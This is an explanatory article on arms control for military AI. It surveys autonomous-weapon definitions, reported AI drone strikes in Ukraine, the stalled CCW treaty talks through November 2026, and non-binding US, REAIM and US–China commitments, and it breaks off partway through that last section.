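# Arms control agreements for military AI

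## What would an arms control agreement for military AI limit, and who has asked for one?

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit the development, possession, deployment or use of a kind of weapon. The agreement may be legally binding or a political promise. Proposals to extend arms control to artificial intelligence have mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. As of December 2026, states have concluded no binding treaty specific to military AI.

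Arms control agreements differ in which activity they restrict. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites, among other examples, the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed the weapons but capped their number. Other agreements govern only what armies do in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas but not its manufacture or storage.

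Choosing which stage of military AI to limit is awkward. A limit on development affects laboratories, where the same image-recognition software may serve a civilian product. A limit on deployment applies when armed forces put a finished system into service. A limit on use lets them build and hold any system, and relies on them to show restraint during a war. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), written for the UN Human Rights Council, the South African jurist Christof Heyns observed that clear lines are hard to draw because robotics advances in small steps and the same platform can defuse bombs or carry them.

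International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality), and to take precautions. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether the law would forbid a new weapon they are studying or acquiring. Those reviews are internal, as Heyns pointed out, and no state has to publish the result. Much of the political argument is over whether existing law is enough.

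Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop". A person in the loop must decide before anything fires, while a person on the loop watches and can override the machine. Heyns doubted the second arrangement because a supervisor with nanoseconds to react and no access to the information behind the machine's output is in practice out of the loop.

Some military AI falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out objects in surveillance video for analysts. Such software can shape a decision to strike even though a person gives the order. Another example is AI used in nuclear command and control, the people and systems through which states authorise and launch nuclear weapons. In slides for a machine-learning workshop, the political scientist Allan Dafoe listed autonomous nuclear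 retaliation among the threats to strategic stability. A ban on autonomous drones would not cover either use, and keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch would require a separate commitment.

### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

When Heyns wrote in 2013, no army had deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. Reports since then describe two such deployments in Ukraine, with better evidence for one than for the other.

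The earlier reported strike became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates it to around mid-2024, near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, and treats it as unconfirmed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten Ukrainian drones hit a field and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. He has commercial reasons to advertise such a result, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

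There is physical evidence for the later episode. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The *Times* relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. The drone carried an Nvidia computer. Nvidia does not sell that model in Russia, but resellers do, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

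According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the operators had programmed the aircraft to destroy propane tanks and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and blew up near sheltering civilians. Humans chose the kind of object to attack and software steered towards it, but nothing in this account suggests that software picked those three people as targets. A treaty definition would have to settle how much of the choosing a machine must do before the weapon counts as autonomous.

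### Dafoe's agenda and the wider concern

Other researchers came to arms control through worry about AI in general. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concentrates on extreme risks. Its section on international security mentions autonomous weapons early, listing them with AI-enabled hacking and political influence campaigns as near-term challenges, but most of the section is about a race between states or firms for advanced AI of any kind.

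Dafoe defined a technology race as a competition in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains. Competitors therefore have reason to trade away safety, transparency and accountability for a better chance of finishing first. If powerful systems can be deployed safely only with great caution, a close race pushes everyone to be less cautious than safety requires. Dafoe suggested that races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and asked whether this is true. He also asked what might start a race, and whether a leading team could protect its lead by keeping its research private.

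The remedies he considered run from informal norms through agreements and treaties to standing institutions. He conjectured that cooperation becomes likelier under six conditions:

1. The parties see a strong common interest in success.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Anyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and fast.
5. A party that others cheat loses little, for example because a cheater would need a long time to turn the violation into an advantage.
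6. The temptation to cheat is otherwise low.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first, if governments came to fear that an unrestricted race threatened human existence, and about the second, because in 2018 he judged relations between China and the West to be relatively cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races. He also thought technical work might improve verification and lengthen the warning time.

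Dafoe sketched four models for the institution, from weakest to strongest. The first is an international agency that sets safety standards, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, since without agreed standards nobody knows what counts as compliance. The second would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would hold the dangerous technology, as the atomic authority in the American proposals of 1946 would have held nuclear materials. Those proposals failed, and Dafoe listed their failure among the episodes worth studying.

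The humanitarian campaign against autonomous weapons focuses on what a weapon does to the people it is used on, and usually proposes keeping a person in control of the attack. That would not solve the problem Dafoe describes, because two rival states could have an officer approve every shot and still skimp on testing to get ahead of each other. A ban on autonomous weapons would also not slow a race to build more capable general-purpose AI. Dafoe did describe many near-term challenges as "lite" versions of the later ones, and suggested that their solutions might serve as a foundation. That seems plausible for habits of negotiation and inspection, but less so for the content of the rules, since a rule about when a drone may fire gives little guidance on how to limit research.

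### From a moratorium to two prohibitions

In 2013, Heyns recommended that the Human Rights Council call on all states to declare national moratoria on "at least" the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robotics, until states had agreed on an international framework. Because the moratoria would be national, no treaty would be needed at the start. The list omits research and development, although elsewhere in the report Heyns named them among the activities that disarmament treaties restrict. He considered the freedom of scientific study a powerful argument against regulating research, but warned that technology could creep forward almost unnoticed. According to the UN's press release, which Lawfare reproduced, he called for a pause in "development and deployment", a wider demand than the one in the report.

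He also wanted a panel of experts to propose a framework within a year. Twenty states spoke when he presented the report on 30 May 2013, in what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* describes as the first debate between nations on the subject.

The Campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its public work that spring, wanted a preemptive ban, meaning a permanent prohibition agreed before any army fielded the weapon. Heyns summarised the position of such critics as a blanket ban on development, production and use. In a synopsis dated 21 May 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) nonetheless urged all countries to endorse and carry out his recommendations, including the more modest step of a moratorium. The coalition now seeks instead a treaty that prohibits some systems, above all those that target people, and regulates the rest so that humans keep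 control. If the reports from Ukraine are right, a preemptive ban is no longer possible.

AI researchers also called for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), released at an AI conference that July by the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, asks for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempts defensive systems, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" exempts weapons under sufficient human direction, but the letter doesn't specify how much is sufficient. The signatories expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

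They argued that if any major power pushed ahead, others would follow, starting an arms race. Since the weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials, they would become cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The Zaporizhzhia drone, with its resold commercial computer, fits the forecast about materials. But a treaty's inspectors would struggle to find weapons that anyone can assemble from ordinary parts. By January 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with more than 17,000 other people. The total later passed 34,000.

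Company founders made the next appeal in Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). It was addressed to the parties of the CCW, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. A new expert group under the treaty was about to start work on autonomous weapons. The signatories included Elon Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and founders of Chinese and Russian robotics firms. They implored the parties to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but did not use the word "ban". The accompanying press release, Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), announced that 116 founders from 26 countries wanted a ban on the use of autonomous weapons. Fortune (2017) noted the difference and called the letter "more circumspect".

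In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* went further by committing its signatories to neither take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons nor support anyone who does. It also called on governments to create strong norms, regulations and laws. At its launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals as signatories. Such a pledge withholds some talent and products from weapons development, but it does not bind the arms manufacturers and defence ministries that never signed.

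The most detailed of these proposals came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of humanitarian law. Its position of 12 May 2021 defines an autonomous weapon by what the user does not know. The weapon strikes when its sensors match something to a generalised "target profile", so the person who launched it has not chosen the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC recommended that states adopt two prohibitions in new, legally binding rules:

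- on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.

All remaining systems would face limits. States might confine them to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and exclude objects that become lawful targets only because of how an enemy uses them. States would also limit how long, where and on what scale the systems operate, so that a human judgement made at launch still holds when the weapon strikes. The ICRC also suggested barring the weapons from places where civilians are present and requiring human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off. These rules would probably still allow a system that shoots down missiles at sea, but a drone sent towards fuel tanks in a city without a link to its operator would break several of them.

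Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's position drew on the views of advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and of the US government, which stressed compliance with existing law. He expected the argument to move to definitions, such as what makes a weapon "unpredictable". A paper by the ICRC (2026) repeated both prohibitions in March 2026. In August, the ICRC (2026) asked the CCW's expert group to add the ban on targeting humans to its draft and pressed for treaty negotiations in 2027.

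### Could machines obey the law of war better than soldiers?

Any proposal for a ban has to answer the argument of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed building an "ethical governor" into armed robots to block any use of force that breaks humanitarian law. Heyns, drawing on Arkin's work, set out the argument that such machines do not act from panic, revenge or prejudice. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot at once, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only after someone fires on it. On this view, robots should be judged against the humans who would otherwise decide, and those humans sometimes behave badly. If robots did better, states might even have a duty to use them.

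The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted that they could. Heyns's report cites his work to support the objections that existing sensors are inadequate for telling civilians from combatants, and that applying the open-ended rule of proportionality to complicated circumstances may produce unexpected and deadly behaviour. Heyns took the objection about accountability from other writers, including Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Robert Sparrow.

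Better technology weakens the complaint about sensors most, and cameras and processors have improved a great deal since 2013. But distinction requires more than recognising objects. A weapon must also recognise that a soldier is surrendering, or that a man in plain clothes is taking part in the fighting, and those judgements depend on intention and context. Heyns concluded that compliance would vary with the setting. A system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

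Engineering can do less to solve the problem of proportionality. Software may come to predict civilian deaths better than a staff officer does, but the rule requires weighing those deaths against a military advantage that changes as the fighting changes. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have judged, which no sensor can measure. One answer is to have the commander do the weighing before launch and leave only the remaining steps to the machine. This works if little changes between launch and strike, which is the reason for the ICRC's limits on time and area. Sharkey's objection then supports restricting how the weapons are used, but does not require banning the whole class.

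Greater accuracy does not settle who is responsible for a wrongful death. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of it, and Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for that test to apply. More complex software makes this problem worse. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt takes the opposing view that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for the consequences. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that criminal liability depends on intent tied to a particular attack, and that nobody can check what a jammed drone registered behind enemy lines. Legislators could solve much of this problem without new technology. Heyns mentioned assigning responsibility before deployment (an idea he credited to Arkin), compulsory recording devices, and more emphasis on state responsibility.

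Two further objections would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. Heyns thought it might be wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill anyone, including an enemy soldier, and held that if so, no level of performance could justify it. People who count only lives saved will not accept that premise, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. The other objection becomes stronger as the weapons improve. A state that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and the total number of deaths could rise even if each war kills fewer people.

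## Why have the UN talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 and still have no treaty. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and a few with large armed forces, Russia most openly, oppose new binding rules. More than 100 states want such rules, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years on a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

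### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties took up the subject in 2013, the year Heyns presented his report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they instructed their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, and three such meetings took place between 2014 and 2016. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers could compare views there but had no mandate to draft rules. The parties then created the expert group, which began work in November 2017.

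In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 guiding principles. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, these affirm that the law of armed conflict still applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions about using the weapons. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapons.

Supporters of a ban hoped for more from the Review Conference of December 2021, where the convention's parties took stock of it, as they do about every five years. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that many countries wanted a ban, but that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the opponents. The conference prolonged the talks instead, and the expert group met for another ten days in 2022 (UN, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022).

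In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept this wording. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. During the second session of 2024 he introduced a draft, known as the rolling text, which he revised as delegations commented.

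Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### How one party can stop the rest

The CCW adopts a decision only if no party objects, so a single state can block a proposal it dislikes, and one that only has doubts can withhold agreement until others change the wording. The rule also applies to procedure. When the November 2026 Review Conference opened, Russia held it up by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

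Consensus also makes it easier for delegations to go back on earlier concessions. The expert group treated no part of the text as agreed until all of it was, so a delegation could accept a paragraph in one session and reopen it in the last week, when the others had most to lose. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had done this, bringing changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental, to a text that had taken three years, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the meeting.

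The consensus rule has defenders, including some who want stricter rules on autonomous weapons. It keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks, and any text adopted under it has at least their nominal consent. India and Japan both gave the presence of major military powers as a reason to stay in the CCW. But the rule makes progress very slow, and the parties have not prohibited or restricted a new kind of weapon since they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

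### The argument over meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the attack. In a 2016 paper for the CCW's experts, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes listed what such control would require. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the aim of the attack and the surroundings, and must be able to act or intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

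Governments that agree humans must have a role in the use of force disagree over when they must exercise it. Since 2012, US policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the moment of launch, yet have no influence over the weapon afterwards. Many other states take "control" to imply that someone can still supervise or stop it. On the group's last day, according to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed wording should not require constant direct human control at every phase of use.

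Military practice partly explains this resistance. A defence against incoming missiles may have seconds to react, and a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed cannot receive human approval. But if a state alone decides how much control its own weapons need, as Russia proposes, the standard rules out very little. By the end of 2025, the expert group's drafts no longer included the word "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side meeting at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

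### The draft of December 2025

The compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December that the expert group took into its final year. The draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons for which an operator has set the target's parameters, so it would cover the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, which its operators had programmed to look for propane tanks.

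The draft follows the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the use of all others. It bars states from ever using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that causes unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. It also bars them from using one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. States may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the minimum they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

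For every other autonomous weapon, the draft calls for human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's intervention, even through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
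- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A cap on engagements prevents one approval at launch from authorising an open-ended series of attacks. But the draft sets no maximum in hours, square kilometres or strikes, and it introduces the measures with "should". It also lacks the express prohibition on attacking people that the ICRC has sought since 2021, although a restriction to "military objects" might have some of that effect. Most of the outright prohibitions repeat what humanitarian law already requires of any weapon. The new parts are the detail about control and the rule on manufacture and stockpiling.

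### What changed in the September 2026 report

The expert group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its definition differs from December's. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the new wording as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and the attack must be of a kind that "results in loss of life".

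Sari doubts the chair's claim that the new wording, "operating together", means the same as the old, "functionally integrated". A weather station, for example, may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The old wording excluded the station because the weapon did not need it. The new wording might cover any networked sensor that can contribute to an attack, which would require states to review that sensor's legality.

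The phrase about loss of life looks narrower than the December draft, but the chair recorded an understanding that a system is judged by what it is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. A weapon able to kill would therefore count even on a mission to destroy an empty vehicle. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular formation, and a category from which the machine selects targets. A machine that selects targets from a category is still an autonomous weapon. The drone in Zaporizhzhia meets the description if its operators told it to find propane tanks in general, but it might not if they selected one particular cluster of tanks.

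The chair seems to have dropped the rule on manufacture entirely. On 3 September he told delegates that he had removed a disputed paragraph, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing. The paragraph had probably replaced December's rule on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons.

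Delegations at the preparatory meeting identified other losses from the text. Brazil said that the report fails to recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France said that several subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, both of which were in the December draft. Cuba regretted the loss of the reference to ethical considerations. Brazil also regretted losing the terms "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability", which it said had been in every earlier version. The December draft does not use those words, so they must have been deleted from a later revision.

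Delegations disagreed even about whether the report preserved the two-tier approach. France and Spain thought it did, but Cuba did not. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The parties had failed for a decade to agree on a definition. The report also states that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. Italy added that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", which leaves open the old dispute about when they should do so.

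### Russia, the United States and China

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that such weapons can reduce harm and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States spoke more warmly of the group's work. Its delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for several more years to explain how existing rules apply. The delegate also suggested subgroups on technical and legal questions and a voluntary exchange of national practice, which could serve as a confidence-building measure. The statement did not rule out a treaty. But in 2025 the United States had voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It said the 2025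 resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

China's statement was brief. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a next mandate acceptable to all. Beijing has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but on a very small class of weapons. Its working paper of 2022 gives five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

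1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It learns by itself, beyond what humans expect.

Few armies would want a weapon that they cannot switch off and that kills indiscriminately, and the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, China could support it and still build drones that select their own targets, provided that an operator can recall them. The position lets China join the majority in supporting a ban in principle while giving up little military capability.

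### Is existing law enough?

Both camps accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but those who want a treaty argue that the law leaves too much open. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and New Zealand wanted common standards that would outlast a change of government or technology. Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises a more basic objection in his November article. He writes that the law addresses human decisions, while many AI weapons are black boxes that adapt to their surroundings in ways their users may not foresee.

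Opponents reply that the general duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers already applies to new machines, and that detailed rules may soon be obsolete or may stigmatise useful technology. India raised the concern about stigma and noted that states face different security threats. Some states fear that precise rules would hold back their forces while an enemy ignored the rules.

The September bargaining weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient. Delegations could not agree to write down that an attacker must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, which would have been easy if they all agreed on what the law requires. Türkiye's statement suggests one reason. Türkiye never joined the First Additional Protocol, and it insisted that "must" in the report refer only to duties each state already has. The United States is not a party either. For such governments, a restatement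 could turn a treaty obligation they declined into one that applies to every state. That is a coherent reason to object, but governments that object on this ground concede that the law does not bind all states alike.

The case for new law is even clearer when a proposal goes beyond existing rules. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so states would have to agree to a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, because they could not get one by interpreting existing law.

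### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to secure a negotiating mandate before the conference. Their plan gave an expert group 25 days in 2027, over three sessions, to write a protocol and submit it to that year's annual meeting (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A rival proposal with a 2028 deadline attracted a clear majority early in the week. By the midpoint, campaigners had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

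*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place in private. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations dispute. The proposal now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

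On Friday afternoon the delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. During the night the proposal became a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements". At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday 21 November.

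Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but the specific objections he reports from the final night are Russian. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports that activists also blamed both countries but described the obstruction as largely Russia's.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the mandate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) calls only for "an instrument" by 2028 and no longer mentions prohibitions. The CCW expert group is to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず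 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the group decides by consensus, any party can veto the recommendation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

### Support outside the CCW

Governments had already been gathering support at meetings where Russia has no veto. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. West African states made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Later that month, Austria hosted delegations from more than 140 countries at a conference in Vienna. States could endorse the chair's summary of the conference, and the number that did so kept growing, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article in Løvold's newsletter.

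A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution but cannot bind a state that votes against it. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India opposed and China abstaining. Another passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to informal consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 to 5, this time with the United States joining Russia in voting no. The resolutions asked for reports and consultations and did not start treaty negotiations, so states could vote yes without committing to much.

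In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. This gave campaigners a date to organise around, but there was no way to enforce it. The CCW's new timetable runs two years past Guterres's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December.

### A treaty without the major powers?

States that want binding rules could negotiate them in the General Assembly or among themselves, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks these are now their only options. Singapore raised the main objection in September, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities didn't join. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also advised against leaving the CCW because separate forums might harden the divisions.

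Singapore's objection is hard to answer in the case of the war in Ukraine. A treaty that Russia refuses to join would not oblige it to ground its AI-guided drones, and Ukraine would then have reason to hesitate too. The holdouts would also include smaller powers. Türkiye, a leading exporter of military drones, told the expert group that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding agreement.

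An agreement that all these states could accept would probably resemble the September report or be weaker. It would include a shared definition and a general commitment to human judgement, and it might lead armies to exchange information about testing. But Russia and Türkiye say they need no new obligations, so they would have little reason to change what they build or how they use it.

A stricter treaty among willing states would at least bind its members' own forces and, if it covered transfers, their arms companies. It would do more good if countries with large defence industries joined, but it is doubtful that they would. In September, Germany called the CCW the right place for the work, and France, though willing to negotiate a future instrument, offered to help find a mandate everyone could agree on.

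## What have the United States, China and other states agreed to short of a treaty?

Since 2023, governments have made several political commitments on military AI. The most widely endorsed are a declaration drafted by the United States and the texts from three international summits. The United States and China have also said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of these commitments is legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states keep them.

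### The American declaration

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The text, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command. Under its ten measures for managing the technology, states should review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences, and test systems throughout their service life. They should also train staff not to trust the software too readily, and build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

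The declaration does not ban any weapon. Each state decides which measures are "appropriate", and the United States had to change little because the text closely followed existing Pentagon policy. The February version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the drafters had dropped it by November.

Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by then. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries. The delegates planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. China and Russia had not endorsed the declaration.

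The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. The United States has since rejected other texts with similar aims, though those rejections do not cancel its support for the declaration. But American officials wrote the declaration, recruited its supporters and convened their meeting, so the process is unlikely to make much progress if the United States loses interest.

### Three summits

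The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and researchers attend alongside governments. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, compared support for the summits' three outcome documents. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, lists the states that support the latest one.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
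|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, 35 signed the declaration during the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. The declaration also calls on states to tell each other how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government can withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

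The 45 endorsers include Ukraine and Türkiye, which both make and use military drones, and the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan. Russia, India and Israel are not among them. Several delegates told Reuters that some governments hesitated because they did not know how relations between the United States and Europe would develop (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Before the meeting, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* noted that the United States had already stopped driving the process. RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth summit.

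Some of this work has moved to the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations. The resolution provided for informal exchanges in Geneva that were open to any member state but had no mandate to write rules.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Press reports had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but the leaders did not announce one.

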